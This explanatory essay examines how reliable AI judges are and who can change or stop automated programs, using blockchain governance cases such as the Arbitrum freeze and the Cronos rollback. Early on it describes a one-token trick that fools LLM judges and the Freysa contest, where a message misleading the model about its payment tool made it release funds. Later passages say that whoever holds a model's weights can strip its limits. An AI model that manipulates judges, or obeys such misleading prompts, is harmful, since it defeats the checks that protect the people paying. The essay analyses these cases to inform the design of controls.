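An AI judge's error rate depends on the model, the task, and whether anyone is trying to fool it. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of answers to hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. One answer in each pair was objectively correct. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, chose the correct answer only slightly more often than chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, was right about 75% of the time.

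Those models are old, and current ones would probably do much better on the same questions. But a judge also has to evaluate work by newer agents, which can make subtler mistakes. Even the best model in *CyberChainBench* missed more than two-fifths of the flaws in smart contracts, so a customer who paid for every contract where it found no flaws would have paid for many faulty ones.

Deliberate manipulation can produce much stranger errors. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested models that compare an answer with a reference solution. The models often accepted responses that contained only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Training a model on such examples made it far more resistant to them, so developers can repair a weakness of this kind once someone has found it.

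A public contest in November 2024 had already shown how persistent people can be when money is at stake. Its organizers gave an AI called Freysa control of a prize and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay a fee to send a message trying to persuade it otherwise. The fee rose with each message, and most of it went into the prize. The first 481 attempts failed. The 482nd misled the model about what its payment tool did, and the model released about $47,000. The blockchain carried out the transfer correctly. Freysa was a game that invited people to attack it, and the model behind it is long out of date, so its failure is weak evidence of how easily a current model would give in.

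### One hundred attempts

Suppose an AI judge wrongly passes 1% of bad deliveries, and a dishonest supplier submits 100 of them. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Bad deliveries submitted | Judge wrongly passes 1% | Judge wrongly passes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A judge that is right 99% of the time may therefore be good enough for occasional purchases from honest suppliers, but not for a supplier that can keep trying to fool it without penalty.

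But the errors may not be independent. Suppose the judge's only weakness is a certain kind of forged safety certificate. A supplier submitting 100 bad ladders will get all of them through if it uses such certificates and none if it doesn't. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that all 100 get through and a 99% chance that none do. The average is still one bad ladder per 100, but the company's loss is now less likely and much larger. The risk grows if the supplier can learn from its rejections. Freysa's players could read earlier attempts, so their chances probably changed from one message to the next.

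Correlation also matters when the company adds a second judge. If each judge wrongly passes 1% of bad deliveries and their errors are independent, both will pass only 0.01%, and the chance that at least one of 100 bad deliveries gets through falls to about 1%. But if the second judge accepts half of the bad deliveries that the first one misses, the chance is 39%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A second judge from another AI company therefore adds less protection than it would if its errors were independent.

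Limiting the number of attempts is often more effective than improving the judge. If errors are independent, a supplier with three attempts has about a 3% chance of success. The company could also charge for each rejected delivery to make guessing expensive. But a supplier that has used up its attempts can come back under another name. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent's cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity, which someone outside the program would have to verify.

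Their contract would also call in an overseer only when a delivery fails, so if the judge wrongly passes a ladder, the program pays and nobody checks the ladder again. The company could have an employee inspect a random tenth of the deliveries that pass. A supplier that got ten bad ladders past the judge would then have about a 65% chance of being caught at least once.

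## Deciding who may change or stop the program

Suppose an inspector discovers that the AI judge keeps accepting ladders with forged safety certificates, and the company wants its payment program to stop paying for them today. If nobody can change the program, it will go on paying. If the finance manager can change it, the fix may take minutes, but the manager could also remove the $10,000 cap, and so could anyone who stole the manager's password.

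Different blockchain projects have given the power to change or stop a program to nobody, one person, groups of signers or everyone who owns a token. They have also added waiting periods and pause buttons.

### No key: the Parity wallets

If a contract has no upgrade key, there is no key for attackers to steal and no keyholder for them to bribe or threaten. However, a mistake in the contract may be permanent.

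In 2017, many Ethereum users kept their money in wallets, made by the company Parity, that let several people control an account together. Each wallet used one shared program, called a library, for most of its code. This resembled the two-part design that developers use for upgrades, except that the library's address was fixed, so nobody could point a wallet to a new library if the old one failed.

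The library was built like a wallet, and nobody had claimed ownership of it. In November, a user called devops199 became its owner by running the function for setting up a new wallet, then ran another function that deleted the library. This blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, according to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos. The ether was worth about $162 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, and Parity had heard about the weakness three months earlier. It had treated the warning as a suggested improvement and left the fix for a routine update.

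The owners could not move their ether because the code for sending it was gone. Nobody had stolen it, they still had their private keys, and the blockchain still showed what each wallet held. CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze* reported that Parity had "no timeline" for releasing the money and that doing so might require a change to the whole platform.

A Parity developer proposed that change in April 2018 as EIP-999, a hard fork that would have put a repaired library at the old address. It would have taken ether from no one, which makes it easier to defend than the fork that reversed the DAO theft. But about 55% of the ether in an informal poll was cast against it, and Ethereum never adopted it. Opponents worried that it would split Ethereum again and make rescues a habit. The Parity wallets held roughly half a percent of all ether, far less than The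 DAO had, so fewer people had a stake in this rescue. Users of an immutable contract may still get a remedy if enough people want one, but they can't count on it.

### One key or several signers

One person with an upgrade key can act quickly, but one stolen password or one dishonest employee is enough to defeat the constraint. Requiring several people to sign can reduce this risk. If each of five managers independently has a 2% chance of being corrupt or hacked in a given year, the chance of at least three being corrupt or hacked that year is about 0.008%.

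Collecting signatures takes time, though, and an attack may be over in minutes. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, treat the choice as a problem of weighing costs. A companion post, *Legitimate Overrides*, gives their formula, which in words is:

expected cost = standing cost of the power + the sum, over possible incidents, of probability × (response time × rate of loss + disruption to others).

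According to the post, the median time to contain an attack was about 30 minutes where a small set of key holders could act, about 90 minutes for councils, and days for votes. The results below come from applying the formula to the payment program, using the first two of these response times and invented figures for everything else. The account holds $500,000, there is a 5% chance each year of a flaw that leaks $2,000 an hour, and anyone who controls the upgrade key can empty the account.

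| Who can change the program | Response time | Expected loss from the flaw | Expected loss from abuse of the key | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 30 minutes | $50 | $10,000 | $10,050 |
| Any three of five managers | 90 minutes | $150 | $40 | $190 |
| A vote of all staff | 3 days | $7,200 | $0 | $7,200 |

The table doesn't account for the harm of interrupting ordinary purchases or the possibility that someone rigs the vote. Different figures could also change the ranking. If a flaw could empty the account within an hour, for example, even the three managers would usually be too late to stop it.

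The response times come from a collection of 705 attacks and 137 interventions, not from an experiment, so projects with a small set of key holders may also have had teams that watched more closely, or faced attacks that were easier to stop. A fast response also doesn't guarantee success. Somebody tried to intervene for 80.6% of the money at risk, but only 26.5% was recovered.

The low figure for three managers holds only if they fail independently, and one good deception can fool all of them. On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes how they posed as a trading company, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to gain trust. They eventually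 got Drift's security council to provide signatures that worked like a blank check. Drift had no waiting period during which someone could have noticed and canceled the transactions.

A pause button gives a manager less power than an upgrade key, because someone who can only stop payments can't remove the cap or send money anywhere. The company could therefore let any one manager pause the program and require three to change it. A malicious or careless manager could still stop the company from buying a pump during a flood, so a pause should probably end automatically after a day or two unless others extend it. Elem and Talmon also find that actions aimed at a single account or feature contained losses about as successfully as actions against a whole application or network, and slightly faster at the median. This suggests that a narrow power is often nearly as effective as a broad one.

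### Delays: Compound's payout error

A timelock is a program that delays an approved change. The delay gives people time to inspect the change and withdraw their money if they dislike it. Tally, a site for blockchain voting, calls this withdrawal period the "exit window." A timelock would have helped Drift, but timelocks also delay repairs.

In late September 2021, voters at Compound, a lending service whose token holders vote on its code, approved an upgrade with an error in a comparison. The error let some users claim far more of Compound's token, COMP, than they had earned. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that nobody had a switch to stop the payouts and that any change required a seven-day process. At first about 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, was at risk. A few days later, someone used a publicly available function to move about 200,000 more into the faulty contract.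 Users kept claiming tokens while the repair waited. Leshner could only ask people to return them, and some did.

The faulty upgrade had been through the same process. Waiting gives people an opportunity to find a mistake, but somebody still has to look.

The purchasing agent's company could let anyone with the authority to change the rules lower the cap or remove a supplier at once, but make them wait three days to raise the cap or add a supplier. An attacker with the upgrade key couldn't loosen the rules before someone had a chance to object, and a manager could still stop the payments for forged certificates today. But some changes are hard to classify, because a repair that blocks one kind of bad payment may accidentally allow another, as Compound's voters discovered.

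### Votes for sale: Neutron

Letting token holders vote on changes gives the decision to people with a stake in the result, and no small group can act alone. But anyone can buy tokens. Taking over a program by vote is profitable whenever

cost of enough votes < value that the votes control.

In September 2026, that cost was $20,200 on Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into long-term maintenance a few months earlier. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the buyer gained control of two applications, Astroport and Drop, whose contracts held $9.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.2% of what they controlled. The applications still held other valuable assets after Neutron's own token had become cheap.

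*Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) gives the winning proposal's title as "AI Agent Takeover", but the title is not evidence that an AI was involved. The attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before an expedited vote closed, according to *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (Whale Alert, 2026), so opponents had almost no time to respond. The attacker got $1.8 million out before emergency pauses on Neutron and the neighboring Cosmos Hub trapped the rest.

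Sometimes an attacker can take control without buying votes. In 2022, an attacker borrowed enough voting power to control a project called Beanstalk, approved the transfer of about $77 million of users' assets, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction (Ethereum Name Service, 2026). In 2023, voters at another project, Tornado Cash, approved a contract whose behavior changed after the vote and gave an attacker control.

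Neutron's voting process worked as programmed, just as The DAO's split function had. The attacker didn't need to find a flaw in Astroport or Drop, because control over their code could be bought.

### The Arbitrum freeze of April 2026

Arbitrum One is a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and settles them on Ethereum. In the KelpDAO theft, a bridge accepted a forged message, and the thieves ended up with 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, at an address on Arbitrum One. Two days after the theft, Arbitrum's security council moved the ether without the address's private key, which only the thieves had.

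Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* describes the council as 12 people elected by token holders. An ordinary change to the network's software usually takes at least 42 days from the first poll, but in an emergency the council can make any change immediately if nine members sign. Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026) reports that nine voted for the freeze. One member, Griff Green, described "countless hours of technical, practical, ethical, and political debate." Green had helped lead the recovery effort after the DAO theft ten years earlier.

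Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains what the council did:

1. It replaced the code of the inbox, the contract on Ethereum through which people send instructions to Arbitrum One. The new code included a function that could send an instruction in another address's name, without that address's signature.
2. It used this function to send an instruction in the thieves' name, which moved their ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance could control.
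3. It put the old code back.

The three steps ran as one indivisible transaction, so no one else could use the temporary function. Travers Smith notes that the network didn't stop or split. Arbitrum's users didn't have to install anything, so they couldn't refuse the change as Ethereum's miners could have in 2016.

The freeze happened on April 20, Eastern time, the date given in The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Arbitrum's announcement puts it at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day. It was already April 21 in universal time, which probably explains the mistake.

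#### The arguments in the forum

Most people who replied to the announcement supported the freeze, including those who worried about it. Their best argument was that a full vote would have given the thieves weeks to move the ether. The Defiant reports that the thieves moved $1.5 million of their other funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin soon after the freeze. The council also had information from law enforcement about the thieves' identity, and it left the decision about what to do with the ether to a vote. In May, 90.96% of the votes cast favored releasing it to a fund for the victims, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), although a court order had by then restricted the transfer.

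Robby Greenfield called the freeze "the right call" but set out the main worry, which was that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that deals with Arbitrum through Ethereum, and that nothing in the code stops it from adding the function again for another purpose. The commentator Duo Nine, quoted by The Defiant, concluded that with a good justification "any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet." Others asked when the council may impersonate an address, whether the authorities must request it and how soon a vote must follow.

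The council itself chose the scope of its action, which one reply praised as narrow. The constitution lets the council install any software in a "true security emergency", and gives the example of a critical vulnerability that threatens one of Arbitrum's own chains. The thieves had exploited a weakness in the system around KelpDAO's bridge, not in Arbitrum. The wording can cover such a case, but the council had to read it broadly. "True security emergency" is as vague as "fit for purpose", and the people it is meant to restrain are the first to interpret it. Token holders can reduce the council's powers or remove its members, but only afterward.

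The freeze was easy to defend because nobody seriously disputed the theft, the ether was at a known address and no other user lost anything. But the same nine signatures could also freeze an innocent person's money by mistake. After the vote in May, a delegate in the discussion of the release, Arbitrum DAO's *[Constitutional] AIP*, said the DAO still needed a standing policy on frozen assets.

Arbitrum isn't an isolated case. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

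### Who holds the keys to an AI's limits

The company controls the purchasing agent's payment program, but the developer of the underlying AI model usually controls the rest. The developer can retrain the model, rewrite the instructions it receives before each conversation, and adjust the filters that screen requests and answers. The company may notice only that its agent has started to behave differently.

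A small change to a chatbot's instructions can have large effects, and a review process can't prevent it if one person can bypass the process. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions and to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review.

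Developers also write safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that a model needs before they train it further or release it. These are promises, not programs, but they govern how strict the filters and other controls must be. The developers have revised them repeatedly:

- In April 2025, OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said that it would announce any such change publicly.
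- In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it released the first model to which it applied the standard.
- In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down.
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever adequate safeguards weren't ready. It argued that pausing alone would achieve little if competitors carried on, and promised regular public reports on risk instead.

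A developer can have good reasons to revise its framework. Nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026, and Google DeepMind's revision added protections. But the developer has the power to change the rules that bind it, so when it loosens one that has become burdensome, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or escaping a commitment.

Some researchers would therefore give a wider group the power to change or stop the program. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called ETHOS, which would register AI agents on a blockchain and sort them into four levels of risk. Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would vote on the rules, approve high-risk agents and withdraw approval from agents that break the rules. Smart contracts would carry out the decisions,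 for example by freezing an agent's deployment.

ETHOS would require validators to deposit tokens, which they would lose for approving false information. It wouldn't simply give each token a vote. Experts could count for more in their own field, as a doctor might on medical AI, and so could people with a record of reliable participation. The Neutron attacker bought votes in 12 minutes, but an attacker couldn't buy a reputation that quickly. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an expert in AI bias, though, and whoever does so holds a kind of upgrade key. Patient attackers could also earn a good reputation before attacking, much as Drift's attackers did.

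A vote that takes days can set the purchasing agent's rules, but it is also too slow to stop a purchase. Chaffer and colleagues propose letting smart contracts impose some penalties automatically, based on reports about the agent's behavior, but this brings back the problem of false reports. The proposal is only a design, and developers would still have to be persuaded or compelled to connect their systems to it.

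### Making an override power accountable

ENS gives its security council much narrower power than Arbitrum gives its own. ENS token holders vote on changes to the naming service and on spending from its treasury, and the eight-member council can cancel a malicious proposal that they have approved. The differences between the two councils show what a company or an AI developer would have to specify.

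Arbitrum's council can install any code in an emergency, while the ENS council, under its main mandate, can only cancel a proposal that is waiting to take effect. It can't rewrite the proposal, submit another or access the treasury. Thieves who tricked ENS council members into signing, as happened with Drift's council, could block decisions but couldn't take any money.

**Threshold.** The ENS council needs five of eight signatures to act, while its previous council needed four. A higher threshold makes abuse harder, but it also lets absences block a rescue more easily. Neither the ENS council nor Arbitrum's can act if four members are unreachable.

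Every ENS proposal that passes waits two days before it takes effect, and the council can act only during that delay. A similar delay on Neutron might have given people a chance to stop the takeover before any money moved.

ENS has written down the conditions for cancelling a proposal. They include votes obtained by fraud or with borrowed tokens, and for some kinds of bribery the council must publish documentary evidence. Unpopularity alone is not a ground for cancellation. Written conditions still need interpretation, but they let other people check the council's reasons against a text written before the dispute.

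After two years, anyone can run a function that removes the council's power, unless token holders have voted to extend it. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* describes how a renewal failed in June 2026 after the co-founder Nick Johnson, who controlled about half of the delegated votes, voted against the proposed members. ENS then adopted the higher threshold, background checks and a procedure for removing members, and seated a new council before the old one's term ended. The deadline forced a real review, but Johnson alone was able to decide its outcome, and he is now on the council.

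An AI developer could accept similar terms for its safety framework. The developer could strengthen a safeguard at any time, but to weaken one it would have to publish its reasons, give 30 days' notice and get signatures from several people outside the company. Any emergency exception would lapse after a fixed period. A program could check the signatures and count the days, but the developer could bypass it if it ran on the developer's own machines.

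## Finding out who controls the machines the program runs on

Suppose the company destroys the upgrade key to its payment program, so that no manager can raise the purchasing agent's $10,000 cap. The program still runs on a server. A technician with full access to the server could edit the record of past payments, restore last week's backup, or install a different program under the same name. The cloud provider that owns the server could do the same, as could the agent if it got the technician's password.

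On a blockchain, the other computers would ignore one dishonest operator's altered records, but enough operators acting together can change what a contract does, even if it has no upgrade key. On many newer blockchains, a block counts only if validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power sign it. Validators with a third of the voting power can stop the chain by switching off their computers, and those with more than two-thirds can restart it with different software or a different history. A contract's safety from validators depends on how many separate people hold that much voting power and what would make them agree.

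### How an attacker emptied Tectonic

Cronos is a blockchain that the exchange Crypto.com launched in 2021. Its largest lending service, Tectonic, held about $122 million in deposits, close to half of everything on Cronos. Tectonic let people borrow one token against another and used a price feed to value the collateral. On August 30, 2026, an attacker took advantage of this. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs the attack from records that no longer exist on the chain:

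1. The attacker deposited $5 million in dollar-backed tokens.
2. They borrowed all the TONIC that Tectonic had, deposited it as collateral, and borrowed it again. (TONIC is Tectonic's own token, which people rarely trade.) They repeated this 98 times in one transaction, until their recorded collateral came to about two-thirds of all TONIC in existence.
3. They spent about $1.4 million of borrowed money on buying TONIC. Because so few people traded it, its price rose almost 300-fold in seven minutes, and the price feed followed.
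4. They borrowed $120.4 million, which was all the cash in Tectonic's nine lending markets.

If a service lends $80 against every $100 of collateral, tokens worth $1 million support a loan of $800,000. At 300 times the price, the same tokens support a loan of $240 million. The attacker had no reason to repay, because the collateral would be nearly worthless once the price fell.

The attacker had also rehearsed. Twelve days earlier, they set up the contract that later received part of the money, and they passed about $1,900 of each of five tokens through it. Two days after that, they tested the bridge they would use to move funds off Cronos.

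### Two hours removed from the record

Within about three minutes of the loan, the attacker was moving money towards Ethereum, where Cronos's validators have no power. According to Cronos's account, summarized in The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), the team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes, but the validators didn't stop the chain until 103 minutes after the loan. By then, $9.19 million had left, averaging about $89,000 a minute, and the last transfer went through 83 seconds before the halt. At that rate, stopping the chain as soon as the team noticed the attack would have saved roughly another $6 million.

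Restarting the chain where it had stopped would have left the attacker in control of the rest of the money, so the validators went back to block 90,896,188, the last one before the attack, and discarded the 10,961 blocks after it. This removed 1 hour and 54 minutes of history and reversed about $111.2 million of the loss.

Cronos Network (2026) described the halt as a "validator-consensus emergency action" and gave the restart time as 23:49 UTC, about nine hours after the chain stopped. It announced this only the next day, which may be why White reports in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that the chain was offline for almost 24 hours.

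Reports also differ on the size of the theft:

| Account | Taken from Tectonic | Moved off Cronos |
|---|---|---|
| White | More than $75 million | About $6 million |
| Bitquery | $120.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Cronos, as reported by The Block | $120.4 million | $9.19 million |

The lowest figures omit part of the money because many observers counted only the $75.7 million the attacker sent to an ordinary account, not the other $44.7 million sent to a contract. Bitquery and Cronos agree on the total but differ by about $0.9 million on how much the attacker moved off the Cronos chain. Bitquery valued the ether it found in four wallets on Ethereum, while Cronos counted what had left its own chain, so fees, exchange rates or an overlooked wallet could explain the gap.

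### Who paid for the rollback

A rollback can't undo only a thief's transactions. In the 17 minutes around the price manipulation, 236 addresses made 638 trades in one TONIC market, and only three were the attacker's. The rollback erased all 638, along with every ordinary payment on Cronos in the two hours it covered. It also returned the attacker's own $5 million, because that money had reached Cronos before the attack.

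Transactions that involved another blockchain were harder to undo. If a user sent 10 ether from Ethereum to Cronos during the two hours, the bridge kept the ether on Ethereum and credited the user on Cronos. The rollback erased the credit but left the ether in the bridge, so somebody had to notice and correct the records by hand. A user who moved 10 ether the other way would have it on both chains after the rollback. Eight days after the attack, Cronos was still working through such mismatches with exchanges and bridges. Tatum, which supplies blockchain data to software developers, had to reprocess everything from the last surviving block.

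The rollback also seems to have moved the remaining loss to somebody else. It refilled Tectonic's lending markets, but the bridge had already paid the attacker on Ethereum, and the deposits it had received on Cronos in exchange no longer existed. Whoever funded the bridge's payments presumably bore the loss. Cronos doesn't explain in its account what will happen to the $9.19 million. By September 3, the attacker had put nearly all of the ether that Bitquery traced into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' deposits to hide where money came from.

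Cronos called the rollback a hard decision that weighed "the finality users expect from a chain against the funds at risk." Critics said the rollback showed how little independence the validators had. There are relatively few validators, and Crypto.com controls many of them. Others objected to stopping a whole blockchain over an attack on one application.

The rollback probably prevented far more harm than it caused, since people could repeat most of the erased transactions but couldn't replace $111 million in deposits. But the people whose transactions disappeared had no say. The small group behind the rollback reversed what Tectonic's code had done without changing the code, and it could do the same to any other contract on Cronos.

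### Stopping or freezing without erasing

Validators can also intervene without removing any history. In September 2026, the attacker who had bought control of two applications on Neutron moved some of the proceeds to the Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain whose software nobody had attacked. The Hub's validators stopped it for just over 24 hours. Toon reports that this trapped about 1.2 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, worth more than $2.2 million. White, who gives the higher figure of 1.73 million ATOM, reports that during the halt the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM to a wallet controlled by several companies that run validators. Everyone else kept their past transactions but couldn't make new ones until the Hub restarted.

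The Hub stopped again on November 30, this time before any theft. Cosmos Labs, the company that develops its software, had learned of a critical flaw and asked all validators to switch off. Pingoru's *Figment* (2026) reproduces a notice of the plan from one validator, Figment. Cosmos Labs would publish the fix only after validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, and the chain would restart eight hours later. The order presumably mattered because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Validators can use the same power to take an attacker's money or to fix a dangerous flaw in time.

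On Sui, another blockchain, validators used their control of the machines to freeze stolen money without stopping the network. In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on Sui, and moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum. The validators froze the remaining $160 million or so by refusing to process transactions from the thieves' addresses. In a vote that followed, more than 90% of the voting power supported new software that could move the frozen money without the thieves' signatures. The Arbitrum freeze a year later had a similar effect, but there a council of 12 held the power.

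### When operators refused

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit. Bybit used software from a company called Safe to approve its transfers. Communications of the ACM describes how the attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers. The staff thought they were making a routine transfer from an offline wallet to an online one. Their signatures were genuine, so Ethereum's computers processed the theft like any other payment.

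Some people called for Ethereum to reverse the Bybit theft, as it had reversed one in 2016, but its operators didn't. In 2016, the stolen ether was stuck in known accounts for weeks. The Bybit thieves could spend theirs immediately, and with each sale more of it passed to people who had nothing to do with the theft. A rollback would also have undone every other payment made since the theft, on a much larger network than in 2016, and caused the same mismatches at every bridge and exchange that Cronos later had to sort out.

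Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are protected from deliberate rollbacks by the difficulty of coordinating thousands of independent operators, not by mathematics. This is mostly right, but Ethereum's operators regularly install new software together, and in 2016 most of them agreed to move The DAO's ether. Agreeing on a change is harder for them than making it at the same time.

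The Bybit thieves exchanged much of their ether for bitcoin through THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without a company in the middle. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and asked exchanges and bridges to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain's operators could stop trading by vote, so blocking the thieves didn't require rewriting the program. But after the theft, the operators voted 19 to 18 to reopen trading.

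Supporters of neutrality make a serious argument that a service that blocks one customer on request will get more requests, including from governments that want to block dissidents. But the operators knew that much of the money was stolen, and they earned fees from every swap. The Defiant reported that the KelpDAO thieves also used THORChain in April 2026. In September 2026, after a theft from the exchange Bitget that The Block puts at $350 million, THORChain again declined to block the thieves. NEAR, another network for swapping coins between blockchains, acted against them.

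In December 2025, an attacker used a flaw to create counterfeit tokens on Flow, a smaller blockchain, and got away with about $3.9 million. The Flow Foundation announced a rollback, which would restore the chain to an earlier point and have users resubmit their transactions. According to Catenaa, the bridge operator deBridge complained that nobody had warned it and said the rollback could hurt innocent users while leaving the attacker unaffected. The price of Flow's token fell by more than 40%, although news of the attack probably caused part of the fall. Cryptonewz's *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* (2025) reports that Flow dropped the rollback after the objections and chose instead to restrict the accounts involved and destroy the counterfeit tokens.

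Sometimes victims get money back without any override. On September 6, 2026, someone withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin through a bridge. Liquid's operators halted their network, but the coins were already on Bitcoin, which they did not control. Narula (2026) stressed that the problem was in Liquid, not Bitcoin. The people who took the coins claimed to be friendly hackers and returned 3,400 bitcoin after negotiations. White reports that they kept about 600, worth about $48 million.

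### A rough test

These cases suggest a simple rule. People are likely to override a program when

*V* > *C* + *B* + *T*,

where *V* is the value they can still recover, *C* is the cost of coordinating, *B* is the harm to bystanders, and *T* is the loss of trust in the system. Only recoverable money counts towards *V*, so for Cronos it was $111.2 million and not $120.4 million. Elem and Talmon's formula helps a project decide who should hold an override power. This one is a guess about when people will use such a power.

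| Case | Recoverable value | Main costs | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cronos, 2026 | $111.2 million | Two hours of everyone's transactions | Rolled back the chain |
| Sui, 2025 | About $160 million | Loss of trust, but little disruption | Froze the money and moved it |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Over $2.2 million | A day without service | Halted the chain and moved the money |
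| Flow, 2025 | At most $3.9 million | Erased transactions and angry partners | Dropped the rollback and targeted the accounts involved |
| Ethereum after Bybit, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion, but falling quickly | Thousands of operators and a very large number of bystanders | Nothing |
| THORChain after Bybit, 2025 | Whatever had yet to pass through | Lost fees and a reputation for neutrality | Reopened trading by one vote |

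The test fits Cronos well, because a few validators could save nearly half of the money on the chain. It also fits the 2016 hard fork and the Arbitrum freeze, where the stolen ether sat at known addresses and nobody had to undo other people's payments. The form of the intervention also matters, since Flow's rollback failed the test but the less disruptive, targeted version passed.

The Parity wallets are harder to explain, because Ethereum's users declined to release about $162 million even though doing so would have taken nothing from anyone else. The Cosmos Hub's validators stopped an entire blockchain over a small fraction of that amount. The test could still fit the Parity case if releasing the money would have greatly damaged trust in Ethereum. But nobody has measured *T*, and if we infer it from what people decided, no decision can ever prove the test wrong.

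The test also treats the costs and benefits as if they fell on one person. THORChain's operators would have lost fees and perhaps their reputation, while the recovered money would have gone to Bybit. A better test would count only what matters to the people who must agree. Even that wouldn't fully explain why THORChain and NEAR treated the Bitget thieves differently. Their operators may have different convictions, and one changed vote would have reversed THORChain's decision in 2025 even with the same costs and benefits.

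News reports also overrepresent large thefts and dramatic rescues. Nobody expects a blockchain to halt over a $900 theft, and most unwanted results of smart contracts probably stand because no one with the power to reverse them cares enough. Someone relying on a contract therefore has most reason to worry about the operators when the contract holds a large share of the chain's money, its assets can't leave quickly, and a few people could agree to intervene.

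### A copied model needs no followers

Overriding a blockchain takes many people because a blockchain is useful only if others accept its records. If someone alone runs a version of Ethereum in which he owns a million ether, no one will accept that ether as payment. Even Ethereum Classic needed miners, exchanges and buyers to remain in use. An AI model doesn't depend on other people's acceptance. If someone copies a model's weights and changes them, the model will still write programs and answer questions for him, even if no one else uses his version.

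Someone who holds a model's weights can remove its limits without coordinating with anyone. There is no shared system in which to lose trust, and any harm falls mostly on others, so almost any personal benefit is enough reason to do it. If 10,000 people download a model and ten of them want its limits gone, each of the ten can remove them from their own copy, whereas ten out of 10,000 equally powerful blockchain operators could not override the chain's rules.

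Many developers avoid this by hosting their models. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The developer can filter the requests, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. These limits can work well against customers, but they don't bind the developer, who can override them with the agreement of even fewer people than Cronos needed. They also fail if someone steals the weights.

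When a developer releases a model's weights, control passes to whoever runs the model. The purchasing agent's company could run it on its own server, where the developer couldn't change its behavior overnight or withdraw it. But anyone who holds the weights can also remove the limits that the developer trained into the model. The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, just as the validators of Cronos couldn't recall the money that had reached Ethereum.

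A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a model that never learned the material can't reveal it.

But breaking into software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it, and customers want a model that can program. The filtered model could therefore still be good at hacking. If it proved too good, a developer that had already published the weights couldn't withdraw it.

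If the company's bank refuses payments above the purchasing agent's spending cap, the cap will still hold after someone changes the model's weights. This works because the agent needs something the bank controls. A model that writes harmful programs on its owner's computer may need nothing from anyone else except the chips it runs on.

### Putting the limit in the chip

Some researchers therefore want to build limits into the hardware. The main technique, remote attestation, lets a chip prove to someone far away which software it is running:

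1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip loads a program, it calculates a fingerprint of the code. If anyone has altered the program, the fingerprint will be different.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key.
4. The model's developer, who has supplied the weights only in encrypted form, checks the signature. If the fingerprint belongs to an approved program, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights inside a protected part of the chip.

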